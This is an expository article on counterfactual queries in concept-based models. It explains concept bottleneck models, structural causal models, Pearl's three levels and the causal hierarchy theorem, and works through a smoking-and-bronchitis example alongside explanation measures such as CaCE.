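# Counterfactual queries in concept-based models: what they require and how they are evaluated

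## What are concept-based models and structural causal models?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that makes its prediction through variables people can name, called concepts. Given a chest scan, it might first estimate whether the patient smokes and whether she has bronchitis, then work out a diagnosis from those estimates. An ordinary neural network would instead reach the diagnosis through thousands of internal numbers with no agreed meaning. Because the concepts have names, a user can ask how a particular case would have turned out had one of them been different. For example, would a patient who smoked and has bronchitis have it if she had never smoked? Such a question is called a counterfactual query. Giving it a precise meaning requires a description of what causes what. The standard description is the structural causal model (SCM), which was developed in the study of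 causation, independently of neural networks.

### Predicting through concepts

The best-known concept-based design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave it its name, reviving an idea from older systems for recognising faces and animals that end-to-end neural networks had since overtaken in accuracy. A CBM works in two stages. An encoder g reads the input X and outputs a list of concepts C. A second function f takes those concepts, and nothing else, and outputs the label Y. The whole prediction is f(g(x)), or in terms of probabilities:

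P(Y, C | X) = P(Y | C) P(C | X)

The right-hand factor is the encoder and the left-hand one is the label predictor. In general, the rules of probability give P(Y | C, X) in place of P(Y | C). Dropping X makes the concepts a bottleneck, because it assumes that the input adds no information about the label once the concepts are known. This assumption is demanding. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of more than a hundred works on CBMs, points out that when the list of concepts is incomplete, either the missing information is lost and accuracy drops, or it leaks through the numerical values of concepts that are supposed to mean something else.

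As an example, let S stand for whether a patient smokes (1 for yes, 0 for no), B for whether the patient has bronchitis, and X for the patient's record or scan, from which a model predicts S and B. S and B both appear in Asia, a textbook network of eight yes-or-no variables about lung disease. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) used Asia to test a concept model built around a causal graph. The model predicted shortness of breath, which can serve as the label Y when the example needs one.

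Training a CBM in the original way requires data that gives the true concepts and the true label for every input. For knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues had 36,369 data points on which radiologists had graded ten features, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. The label was the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-level scale. For 11,788 photographs of birds, they had 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, and the label was one of 200 species. The bird annotations were noisy, so they set each attribute by majority vote within a species. If more than half the crows were marked as having black wings, they labelled every crow that way. The concept labels therefore describe the species rather than the bird in the photograph. This matters little for identifying species, but it makes the labels poorly suited to questions about an individual bird.

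Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two stages:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the input, while f learns separately to predict the label from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, g comes first, and f then learns from g's predictions, errors included.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error, so that λ sets how much the concepts count.

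The bottleneck reduced accuracy little, if at all. On the X-rays, the sequential and joint models did slightly better than a standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, the joint model had a species error rate of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

The middle layer drew people to the design. A radiologist can read the predicted concepts, notice that the model has mistaken an image artefact for a bone spur, and overwrite that value; f then computes a new grade from the corrected list. Replacing a predicted concept with its true value for that case is called a ground-truth intervention. When Koh and colleagues simulated this on the X-rays, correcting two concepts per image reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Knab and colleagues note that the middle layer also helps with debugging, because a developer can see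 whether a wrong answer began with a misread concept or with a bad step from concepts to label. Their survey includes two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

Someone has to label every training image for every concept, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) lists among the main limitations of CBMs. To avoid this work, many recent systems use a large language model to list relevant concepts and a vision-language model, which scores how well an image fits a phrase, to label the images. Others look for recurring patterns in the data first and name them afterwards. Park warns that labels from a vision-language model are only as reliable as the model itself, which may miss what an individual image shows.

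### Two assumptions of the plain design

The plain CBM treats the concepts as independent given the input. It predicts each one separately and multiplies the results:

P(C | X) = P(C₁ | X) × P(C₂ | X) × … × P(C_k | X)

Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the standard model this way, as separate yes-or-no predictions followed by a label predictor. Under this formula, once the model has read a patient's record, confirming or correcting one concept does not change its estimate of another. If a doctor corrects S from 1 to 0, the estimate for B stays the same. Smoking and bronchitis can still be related across patients, and a model that reads many records may well report them together more often than expected by chance. Park gives an example from the bird data: a black crown usually comes with a black throat and black underparts, but confirming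 the crown does not change a standard CBM's prediction for either.

The other assumption is that every concept affects the label Y directly, since each feeds straight into f and none works through another. De Felice and colleagues object that such a model can be misread. A model that attributes lung cancer to the concepts "smoker" and "cough" seems to imply that a cough remedy would lower the risk of cancer. In the Asia network, smoking affects a patient's breathing only through bronchitis and lung cancer, and a plain CBM cannot represent such a chain.

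Koh and colleagues never said that concepts must cause the label. In their example, swelling may predict arthritis very well without causing it, and a CBM can still use it. So the assumption does not harm prediction. It becomes a causal claim only when someone reads the model's structure as the causal structure of the disease, which is natural when the model's parts have names like "smoker" and "bronchitis".

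### Structural causal models

An SCM is a picture of that kind, drawn on purpose. It describes how each variable in some system gets its value. The formal definition in Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, has four parts:

- a set of observed variables, whose values the model accounts for (also called endogenous variables);
- a set of noise variables, the unobserved causes that differ from case to case and that the model does not explain (also called exogenous variables);
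- one mechanism for each observed variable, which is a function that computes the variable from its direct causes and its own noise (also called a structural equation);
- a probability distribution over the noise variables.

For the smoking example the mechanisms might look like this:

S := f_S(U_S)

B := f_B(S, U_B)

X := f_X(S, B, U_X)

Here U_S covers whatever leads a person to smoke, U_B covers everything other than smoking that affects bronchitis (infections, dust at work, constitution), and U_X covers chance variation in how the record or scan came out. The sign := marks a one-way computation, so B depends on S and not the reverse. All the randomness in the model comes from the noise. Once the three noise values are fixed, the mechanisms determine S, B and X, so a set of noise values describes one patient in all the detail the model represents.

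Every SCM has a causal graph, with a node for each observed variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here, the arrows run from S to B, from S to X and from B to X. Most work on SCMs, including nearly all work on concept-based models, considers only graphs without loops, in which no variable causes itself, directly or indirectly. The arrows into X point the opposite way from the computation in a CBM, because smoking and bronchitis affect the scan and the model infers them from it.

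A do-intervention models acting on a variable by replacing its mechanism with a constant and leaving the other mechanisms and the noise distribution unchanged. Under do(S=0), the first line above becomes S := 0, and B and X follow from their usual mechanisms with that value. In the graph, the intervention removes every arrow into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it. For example, finding that a patient has bronchitis raises the probability that she smokes, but giving her bronchitis, do(B=1), removes the arrow from S to B, so that probability stays at the population rate.

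Observing a variable and setting it can give different results even when the causal arrow runs in the expected direction. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented disease to which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and doctors usually give a drug to those who show it. The drug saves resistant patients and harms the others. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears to help. But if a health official gives the drug to everyone, survival is 25%, and if nobody gets it, 40%. The treated patients did well because most of them were already resistant. Giving everyone the drug removes the arrow from symptom to prescription, so the treated group is no longer mostly resistant.

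The same problem can arise in the smoking example if people in dusty jobs smoke more and the dust also damages their lungs. U_S and U_B are then no longer independent, and smokers will have more bronchitis than smoking alone causes. An SCM can represent this because its noise distribution allows noise variables to be dependent, but someone has to know or assume that the dependence exists.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

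Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this framework, sorts questions about causes into three levels. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) calls them association, intervention and counterfactuals, and pairs them with seeing, doing and imagining.

In a question about seeing, a doctor learns that a patient smokes and asks how likely the patient is to have bronchitis. This probability is written P(B=1 | S=1) and can be estimated from a large enough set of past patient records.

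An example of a question about doing is how many patients in a group would have bronchitis if doctors got them to stop smoking. This is P(B=1 | do(S=0)). A randomised trial could answer it, because choosing at random who stops removes the influence of the usual causes of smoking, which the arrows into S represent.

Imagining covers questions such as whether a patient who smoked and has bronchitis would still have it if she had not smoked. The probability that she would is P(B_{S=0} = 1 | S=1, B=1), where B_{S=0} is the value bronchitis would have taken under do(S=0), and the part after the bar records what actually happened. The expression contains both the imagined S=0 and the actual S=1, a combination that cannot be expressed at either of the other two levels.

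A complete SCM determines the answers at all three levels, the third through a three-step computation that reuses the patient's own noise values in the imagined case. Without the SCM, answers at one level can settle questions at lower levels but not higher ones. Pearl argues that even a perfect trial leaves third-level questions open, because nobody can rerun the experiment on people who have already had a drug to see how they would have fared without it. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every SCM, in a precise mathematical sense, complete data from one level leave questions at higher levels undecided.

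A plain CBM learns from recorded inputs, concepts and labels, which puts it on the first level. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places all supervised learning there, and De Felice and colleagues describe CBMs in particular as purely associative. Letting concepts influence one another does not by itself move a model to a higher level. Park's model drops the independence assumption by sorting images into hidden classes, each with a typical combination of concepts. In the jewellery example, three in four people with earrings also wear a necklace, against one in four without, because both go with being dressed up. When a user confirms the earrings, the model's estimate for the necklace rightly rises, since earrings are evidence that the person is dressed up. Park calls this step an intervention, as is normal in work on CBMs, but on Pearl's scale it is seeing, because putting earrings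 on someone would not change whether she wears a necklace.

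## What does a counterfactual query ask that an intervention does not?

An intervention query concerns a group of patients, whereas a counterfactual query concerns a patient whose history has already happened, and the answer must be consistent with that history. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe intervention queries as forward-looking and counterfactual ones as retrospective. They point out that the claimant in a malpractice case must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the lapse in care.

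### Abduction, action and prediction

Anyone who has a complete SCM can answer a counterfactual query in three steps, which go by names that Pearl gave them:

- Abduction infers the noise of the case from what happened in it. It discards the noise values that could not have produced the observed facts, and the remaining ones keep their relative probabilities.
- Action applies a do-intervention, which sets the variable in question to its supposed value.
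- Prediction runs the other mechanisms again, with that value and the noise that abduction left.

To apply this to the smoking example, the mechanism for bronchitis needs numbers. Let U, short for U_B, be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and let it be independent of smoking. Mechanism 1 is then:

- for smokers (S=1), B=1 when U is below 0.6;
- for non-smokers (S=0), B=1 when U is below 0.2.

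So 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have bronchitis, and a low U means a vulnerable patient. Now take a patient who smokes and has bronchitis. Abduction rules out every value of U above 0.6, because a smoker with such a value would be healthy, and leaves U uniform on [0, 0.6]. Action sets S to 0. Prediction asks how often a value from that range falls below 0.2:

P(B_{S=0} = 1 | S=1, B=1) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3

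The intervention question skips abduction, so U still ranges over the whole interval:

P(B=1 | do(S=0)) = 0.2

Her chance is higher than the population's because her illness is evidence that she is more vulnerable than average. If a doctor knew only that she smoked, U would remain uniform on [0, 1] and the answer would be 0.2. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* places even that question on the third level, because it concerns what would happen under one treatment to people who in fact had another. A smoker without bronchitis must have a U above 0.6 and would also have been healthy as a non-smoker. Averaging over all smokers therefore gives 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.2, the same as the interventional figure. Pearl treats an intervention question as a special case of a counterfactual one. For example, asking what will happen if a shop doubles its price amounts to asking what would happen had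 the price been twice what it is.

Knowing what happened in a particular case can change the answer considerably. In the invented disease to which a quarter of patients are resistant, giving everyone the drug leads to 25% survival. Bareinboim and colleagues also calculated counterfactuals for patients who did not get the drug. Of those who died untreated, only about 2% would have survived with it. Of those who survived untreated, about 11% would have survived with it, so the drug would have killed nearly nine in ten. The 25% figure does not show that the doctors in the story had chosen their patients well.

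The three steps also assume a particular reading of "had she not smoked." They hold the patient's background fixed and override the mechanism that made her a smoker. As *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains, the change then affects only variables downstream of the altered one. Another reading keeps the mechanisms as they are and lets the background change, for example by supposing that a woman like her would have avoided smoking only if she had grown up in a different household. That reading is coherent too, but work on concept-based models generally follows the first, which is standard, and so does everything below.

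### A second mechanism that fits the same data

Mechanism 2 is the same as mechanism 1 for smokers. For non-smokers, it gives B=1 when U is at least 0.8. The table below sorts the population by U and shows who would have bronchitis.

| Value of U | Share of patients | If they smoke | If they do not, mechanism 1 | If they do not, mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20% | yes | yes | no |
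| 0.2 to 0.6 | 40% | yes | no | no |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20% | no | no | no |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20% | no | no | yes |

Under both mechanisms, 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have bronchitis, so a survey would find the same numbers. A randomised trial would too, because U is independent of smoking and making people stop gives the same 20%. Scans would not help to tell the mechanisms apart as long as they depend only on S, B and their own noise. But the patient smokes and has bronchitis, so her U is below 0.6. Under mechanism 2, nobody with a U below 0.6 would have been ill as a non-smoker, so the answer to her question is 0 instead of 1/3.

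The mechanisms differ in which people make up the 20%. Under mechanism 1, smoking harms 40% of the population and helps nobody, while under mechanism 2, it harms 60% and protects 20%. Most doctors would reject the idea that smoking protects a fifth of people from bronchitis, probably rightly, but they would be relying on biology rather than the data. Ruling out such protection is an instance of monotonicity, the assumption that a cause pushes its effect in only one direction. Oberst and Sontag call this assumption plausible but untestable.

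Other mechanisms fit the same data. Suppose non-smokers get bronchitis when U lies between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.8 and 0.9. Again, 20% of them become ill, but the answer for the patient is now 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. Moving these intervals can produce any answer from 0 to 1/3 without changing any survey or trial result.

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which two explanations fit the same trial result but imply opposite answers to a counterfactual question. In the trial, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so the treatment appears to have no effect. One patient took the treatment and died. If the treatment has no effect on anyone, she would have died anyway. But if half of all patients recover only with the treatment and the other half only without it, she would certainly have lived had she not taken it. The trial cannot distinguish between these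 possibilities, and anyone deciding who is to blame for her death needs to know which is true.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes going from counterfactuals to interventions as a kind of projection. Two models can give different answers to counterfactual queries but predict the same results for every intervention. A trial measures only those results, so it can't tell the models apart.

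### The causal hierarchy theorem

Almost every SCM has a counterpart with the same interventional distributions but different counterfactual ones, as mechanisms 1 and 2 illustrate. This follows from the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved. The theorem states that, for almost every SCM, neither the counterfactual nor the interventional level collapses to the level below it. The counterfactual level collapses to the interventional level for a given SCM if every SCM with the same interventional distributions also has the same counterfactual distributions. Similarly, the interventional level collapses to the observational level if every SCM with the same observational distribution also has the same interventional distributions.

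"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. If the observed variables are fixed and each has finitely many possible values, everything an SCM implies about counterfactuals fits into a finite list of probabilities. These probabilities are the coordinates of a point, and SCMs with the same list share a point. The points where a collapse occurs have total volume zero, just as a line across a square has no area. An SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space therefore has zero probability of having a collapse.

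The proof that interventional probabilities don't determine counterfactual ones resembles the slicing of U above. It takes two noise values under which some variable would respond differently to an intervention, and swaps those responses with a small probability. The swap can be chosen so that every interventional probability stays the same while some joint probability of responses changes. This requires only some randomness in how the variables are related, which typical SCMs have.

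An intervention can sometimes determine what would have happened to each individual. If everyone who smoked had bronchitis and nobody else did, the mechanism would be B := S. A trial would find bronchitis in 100% of the people assigned to smoke and 0% of those assigned not to, so each person would have bronchitis if they smoked and would not if they didn't. Bareinboim and colleagues use the same construction, with a coin flip in place of smoking.

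Cases with volume zero can still be common in practice, because real mechanisms, whether natural or engineered, are not drawn from a smooth distribution. In *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2026) tested concept models on images of two handwritten digits whose label is the sum of the digits, so the label would be certain for any given pair. The second digit, however, is partly random. Their program makes it one more than the first 80% of the time (with 9 followed by 0) and otherwise picks any of the remaining digits. What the second digit would have been if the first had been different therefore depends on details of the program that the images do not show.

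The theorem also leaves some counterfactual questions answerable. A failure to collapse means that at least one question stays open, but it may not be the one a user cares about. For example, if non-smokers never had bronchitis, the patient's answer would be 0 under any mechanism. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that causal inference needs assumptions as well as data, and much of their chapter is about which assumptions permit which inferences.

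A concept such as "smoker" is a coarse description of something far more detailed. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to pairs of models, one fine-grained and one built from coarser variables of this kind. Even when the two models match on every intervention, it almost never follows that they match on every counterfactual, so choosing well-defined concepts does not remove the problem.

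### Editing a concept for an observed input

The input to a concept-based model describes a particular case. Suppose the model is given a patient's record and correctly predicts S=1 and B=1, assigning each a probability of 1. If a user then changes S to 0, what should happen to B?

A plain CBM leaves B at 1 because nothing in the model connects the two concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this a standard intervention, which changes only the label prediction, and contrasts it with a propagating intervention, which also updates other concepts. The result of propagating depends on how the model does it. A model that recomputes B from its population mechanism, ignoring this patient's bronchitis, gives 0.2. A model that first infers her noise gives 1/3 or 0, depending on the mechanism it assumes.

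| Treatment of B after S changes to 0 | Probability of bronchitis | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it as predicted | 1 | What label goes with this pair of concept values? |
| Recompute it without the case's evidence | 0.2 | How common would bronchitis be if nobody smoked? |
| Recompute it with the case's noise, mechanism 1 | 1/3 | Would this patient have had bronchitis? |
| Recompute it with the case's noise, mechanism 2 | 0 | Would this patient have had bronchitis? |

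Leaving the other concepts unchanged is correct when they do not depend on the edited one. *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail et al., 2026) makes this assumption. Its inputs are measurements of gene activity in single cells, and its concepts are properties such as cell type or drug treatment. In its causal model, concepts and unexplained noise together produce the measurements, but the model specifies no mechanism by which one concept affects another. To predict what an untreated cell would look like after treatment, the method encodes the cell into concepts and a remainder, changes the treatment concept, and decodes the result with the remainder unchanged. These steps are abduction, action and prediction, and the counterfactual question is about the measurements. The paper distinguishes this from generating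 any cell under the given conditions, which requires no abduction.

An edit may also be a correction. If the patient never smoked and the model misclassified her as a smoker from her record, setting the concept to its true value changes nothing about her. Similarly, Bareinboim and colleagues note that a patient who in fact took a drug has the same outcome as she would under an intervention giving it to her. The sensible response to a correction is to update the model's other estimates given the new fact, which belongs to Pearl's first level, seeing.

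Revising estimates differs from propagating an intervention. Finding that a patient has bronchitis (B=1) changes the estimate for smoking (S), while the intervention do(B=1) does not. A doctor who types S=0 may mean "this patient never smoked" or "suppose this patient had never smoked", and the two edits look identical in most concept models.

### An input observed before the change

Much of the literature would call the doctor's supposition an intervention and write its answer as P(B | do(S=0), X), where X is the patient's record or scan. By the usual convention, the do applies to everything in the expression, including X, so X is observed after the intervention. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's three levels, describes setting one variable and "subsequently" observing the other. X here is therefore a scan taken in the world where the patient does not smoke, but the user's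 scan comes from the world where she does.

Pearl (2015), in *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, separates the two readings by describing a procedure for each. To apply these procedures to the smoking example, suppose that a scan shows inflammation in exactly those patients who have bronchitis.

If everyone were made a non-smoker and then scanned, P(B=1 | do(S=0), X=inflamed) would be the proportion of people with inflamed scans who have bronchitis. This proportion is 1, because everyone with an inflamed scan has bronchitis.

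P(B_{S=0}=1 | S=1, X=inflamed) is the fraction of smokers with inflamed scans who would have had bronchitis had they never smoked. It is 1/3 under mechanism 1 and 0 under mechanism 2.

If the patient's smoking were also always accurately recorded, no non-smoker would have the same record as this patient, so the first procedure would have nobody to count. The expression would then be undefined, but the doctor's question would still make sense.

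In Pearl's example, education raises skill, and skill determines salary. Among people given different amounts of schooling who end up equally skilled, schooling makes no difference to salary. But people who have that level of skill now, some of them without any schooling, would have become more skilled and earned more with additional years of schooling. Pearl remarks that he had never seen the first kind of quantity, which conditions on an effect of the variable being set, posed as a research question in its own right. It serves mainly as a step in calculating other quantities.

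The two readings agree when the edited concept has no influence on the input. For example, a family history recorded before the patient took up smoking would be the same whether or not she smoked, so conditioning on it only selects a type of patient, and the question stays on the second level. A lung scan, however, is an effect of smoking and bronchitis. It already exists when the user asks what would have happened otherwise, so the question is counterfactual, whatever the paper calls it.

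The model by De Felice and colleagues infers a noise variable for each concept from the input, then passes edits to a concept down the causal graph. For a given scan, this has the form of a counterfactual calculation, though they describe it as intervention. They do not claim to recover the true mechanisms, and say that approximating the mechanisms' outcomes, together with the graph, is enough for reliable interventions. That may well hold for population figures, but it does not carry over to the individual patient, because mechanisms 1 and 2 give the same results for every intervention and still give different counterfactual answers for her.

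### Conditioning on the input in P^do(Y | X)

Chen and Zhao derive the quantity that a causal CBM would need in order to predict the label Y for an input X after an intervention on one concept. They write it P^do(Y | X). Their derivation shows where the input becomes a problem. With C for the full list of concepts and the sum running over all their possible values c, it goes:

P^do(Y | X) = Σ_c P^do(Y | c, X) P^do(c | X)

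= Σ_c P^do(Y | c) P^do(c | X)

= Σ_c P(Y | c) P^do(c | X)

The first line applies the law of total probability. The second drops X from the label's probability, which is the bottleneck assumption of any CBM. The last line removes the do from that probability. This step relies on Chen and Zhao's assumption that the concepts include all direct causes of the label and none of its effects, so intervening on a concept leaves the label's mechanism unchanged.

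The factor P(Y | c) is easy to learn from labelled data. The difficulty lies in P^do(c | X), the probability of the concepts given the input after the intervention. By Bayes' rule,

P^do(c | X) ∝ P^do(c) × P^do(X | c)

A causal graph with fitted probabilities gives P^do(c). The remaining term, P^do(X | c), is the probability of this particular scan given the concepts, after the intervention. If the concepts are the only direct causes of the scan, this term equals the ordinary P(X | c), because the intervention does not change how scans are produced. Chen and Zhao do not expect this to hold in general. For instance, dust at work might both cause bronchitis and leave specks on the scan, so in ordinary data patients with bronchitis would have more specks than others. If an experimenter gave everyone bronchitis, dust exposure would be only as common among the ill as in the whole population, and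 specks would be rarer among them than among bronchitis patients in ordinary data. Some concepts may also result from the scan, such as a referral that a doctor makes after seeing it.

Handling such cases would require modeling how inputs look after an intervention. Chen and Zhao point out that nobody has samples of such inputs to train on, and that many powerful image generators produce images but don't give their probabilities. Their own model avoids modeling these inputs by blending the overwritten predictions, which keep the evidence from the input, with P^do(c), which ignores it.

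Suppose, though, that the simple case holds and the concepts are the only causes of the scan. Chen and Zhao's formula is then exact:

P^do(c | X) ∝ [P^do(c) / P(c)] × P(c | X)

In the smoking example, under do(S=0), the ratio in brackets is 0 for every combination with S=1. For the two combinations with S=0, it is 0.2 / (P(S=0) × 0.2) and 0.8 / (P(S=0) × 0.8), which are equal. The formula therefore removes the smokers and leaves the rest in proportion, so the answer is P(B | S=0, X), the proportion of non-smokers with this scan who have bronchitis. For an inflamed scan, that is 1. This is a good answer for a doctor who is correcting a misread smoking status, but not for one who wants to know how a smoker would have fared without smoking, because it describes non-smokers whose scans look the same.

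In an appendix, Chen and Zhao say that their work concerns setting a concept to its true value, and they leave counterfactual questions, in which the concept takes a different value, to future work. They write the counterfactual target as the probability of Y under do(C_j = c'), given X and C_j's true value, c*. By the usual convention, this would condition on an impossible event, since a concept set to c' cannot also be c*. Subscript notation avoids the contradiction. In P(Y_{C_j=c'} | X, C_j=c*), the supposed value c' belongs to a hypothetical world, while the scan X and the true value c* belong to the actual one.

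They add that their type of circuit can compute counterfactuals exactly and efficiently. The calculation is exact once somebody has specified the mechanisms. Their method fits only a table of probabilities for each concept given its causes, and for bronchitis that table contains 0.6 and 0.2 under both mechanism 1 and mechanism 2.

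## Is the question about the model, about the world, or about what would change the prediction?

Whether the patient would have had bronchitis is a question about her body. Work on concept-based models also uses "counterfactual" for questions about the model's behaviour, some of which anyone with access to the model can answer exactly. These questions are easy to confuse because a user may make the same edit for all of them.

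Suppose a CBM correctly predicts S=1 and B=1 from the patient's record and scan. As before, scans show inflammation in exactly the patients who have bronchitis. The label predictor f gives a probability of shortness of breath of 0.9 for anyone with bronchitis and 0.1 for anyone without it, whether or not they smoke. The table below lists four questions about this patient, with answers.

| Question | What determines the answer | Answer |
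|---|---|---|
| What would the model output if its value for S were 0? | The label predictor | 0.9, as before |
| Would she have had bronchitis if she had never smoked? | The mechanisms of the disease | Probability 1/3 under mechanism 1, 0 under mechanism 2 |
| What would the model have predicted from the record and scan she would then have had? | The mechanisms of the disease, the way scans arise, and the model | 0.37 on average under mechanism 1, 0.1 under mechanism 2 |
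| What is the smallest change to her concepts that brings the output below 0.5? | The label predictor | Change B from 1 to 0 |

If a doctor sets S to 0 and f still outputs 0.9, this shows only that f ignores smoking once it has a value for bronchitis. It doesn't show that smoking made no difference to the patient's breathing, because under either mechanism she would probably have avoided bronchitis by not smoking.

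### Questions about the model's own reasoning

We can treat a trained model as an SCM in which every mechanism is known. In a CBM, the mechanisms are the encoder g and the label predictor f. If the model uses random numbers, the user can save and reuse them, so there is no hidden noise to infer. Changing a concept and running the rest of the model therefore gives the exact counterfactual. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because we can read the mechanisms directly instead of inferring them from data.

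Such answers are useful for checking explanations. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe a bird classifier that might report red plumage for every cardinal even though its prediction depends on the crest. Switching off the plumage concept and rerunning the model would reveal this. They state that they measure the effects of the model's concepts on its output, not the effects of inputs.

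Even this kind of question can require choosing among several representations of the same concept value. Rountree and colleagues represent each concept by a list of numbers that records both whether the concept is present and how it appears. Many such lists could stand for "crest present", so the researchers train a second network to sample a suitable one for the given input. Rerunning the model gives its exact output for the sampled list, but another sample could give a different output.

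De Felice and colleagues used a question about the model to look for unfair treatment. Using photographs of celebrities, they invented a hiring manager who favours attractive applicants. Attractiveness affects whether an applicant counts as qualified, and the hiring decision depends on being qualified and having a pointy nose, which the role requires. They then fixed "qualified" and measured how much changing "attractive" still changed the model's hiring prediction. In their causal model the effect was 0.0%, because attractiveness affected hiring only through "qualified". In a plain CBM with a linear label predictor, the effect was 12.3% before they fixed "qualified" and 21.9% afterwards. Fixing "qualified" could not block the effect of "attractive" in that model because every concept feeds directly into the prediction.

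### Causal transparency and causal reliability

A counterfactual answer can be exactly right about a model and still be wrong about the world. De Felice and colleagues distinguish causal transparency from causal reliability. A model is causally transparent to a user who can understand the causal structure of its decisions. It is causally reliable if that structure agrees with the causal mechanisms of what it predicts.

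Their example is a model that looks at a picture of a coloured digit and predicts whether the number is odd or even. It uses two concepts, the number and the colour, and its graph has an arrow from each to the prediction. The model is transparent, since anyone can see that it uses colour, but it is not reliable, because a digit's colour has nothing to do with whether it is odd. A user who asks what the model would have predicted if a green 7 had been red will get a correct answer about the model, possibly "even", although the 7 would still have been odd.

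The experimenters also trained models on data that encouraged this mistake. Every odd digit in the training images was green, and every even digit was red or blue. In the test images the even digits were green. All the models, including the causal one, did badly on these images because their encoders had learned to rely on colour. When the experimenters corrected the number concept, accuracy on odd versus even rose to about 90% in the causal model, a larger gain than in any other. An algorithm that searches data for causal links had proposed an arrow between colour and parity, and a large language model had removed it. So the graph between the concepts was reliable, although the encoder that supplied their values was still biased.

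A model can also reverse cause and effect and still predict well. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and heart attacks from smoking. If a user changes lung cancer to absent, the model may revise its value for smoking. That revision reflects how the model reasons, not what causes people to smoke.

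Reliability in this sense concerns the structure of the graph, but a correct graph is not enough to answer the patient's question. A model built on mechanism 1 and one built on mechanism 2 would both be transparent and have the right arrows, yet they would give different answers to her question.

### How a change in the world would affect the prediction

Some questions involve both the model and the world. Would a classifier that recognises bicycles give a different output if there were no car in the street? Here the change happens in the scene, the photograph changes with it, and the model then reads the new photograph. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, introduced a measure for this. They start from an SCM in which concepts cause the image:

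(C₁, …, C_k) := h(U_C)

X := G(C₁, …, C_k, U_X)

The function h produces the concepts from noise, and it may produce some of them together, as cars and bicycles often are. G is the process that turns concepts into an image. With m for the whole model, from image to output, the causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept C is:

CaCE(C, m) = E[m(X) | do(C=1)] − E[m(X) | do(C=0)]

E is the average over all cases the process could produce. For a concept with more than two values, the same formula compares any two of them. The result depends on the process G as well as on the model. For example, pasting a picture of a car into a photograph is a different process from the one by which cars come to appear in real street scenes.

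Goyal and colleagues illustrate the measure with images of a single bar, labelled by whether the bar is horizontal or vertical. The concept is the bar's colour, red or green. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. With enough training images, the network still learned to ignore colour. Its prediction stayed the same when a bar was recoloured, so the CaCE of colour was 0. Comparing the network's average output on green bars with that on red bars would have been badly misleading, because the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if the two labels are equally common and the network is accurate. TCAV, an established explanation method that measures how sensitive a network is to a concept's direction in its activations, gave colour a score of 1.0, probably because of the same correlation.

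The bars were easy because the experimenters could recolour them without changing anything else. To measure the effect of "male" on a classifier that recognises doctors, one would need to replace every male doctor with a woman dressed and positioned in the same way. Goyal and colleagues approximate such changes with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images from a list of concepts and some random numbers. This generator learns from the same correlated data, so it may add cars whenever it generates bicycles. Goyal and colleagues expect the generator to reduce the problem but not remove it. Ordinary statistical adjustment does not help much, because it requires knowing the common causes of the concepts and the image, and nobody has a full causal graph of natural photographs.

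In the smoking example, if everyone smoked, 60% would have bronchitis, and the model's average output would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If nobody smoked, 20% would have bronchitis, and the average output would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The CaCE of smoking is the difference, 0.32. This calculation allows smoking to change the rate of bronchitis. In the SCM used by Goyal and colleagues, setting one concept leaves the others unchanged. The CaCE would then be 0, because neither the inflammation nor the label predictor responds to smoking alone. They acknowledge that changing a single concept in isolation may be impossible, for instance when two concepts exclude each other.

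The CaCE of 0.32 is the same under mechanisms 1 and 2. It is an average over a population, and a trial could measure it by assigning people to smoke or not, scanning them and running the model. For one particular case, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE):

ICaCE = E[m(X) | do(C=c′, U=u)] − m(x)

Here x is the actual input, u is the situation that produced it, and c′ is the new value of the concept. The first term is the model's average output on the inputs that the same situation would produce if the concept had the value c′. In the benchmark, the situations are restaurant visits and the inputs are reviews of them. Averaging individual effects over many cases gives an estimate of CaCE.

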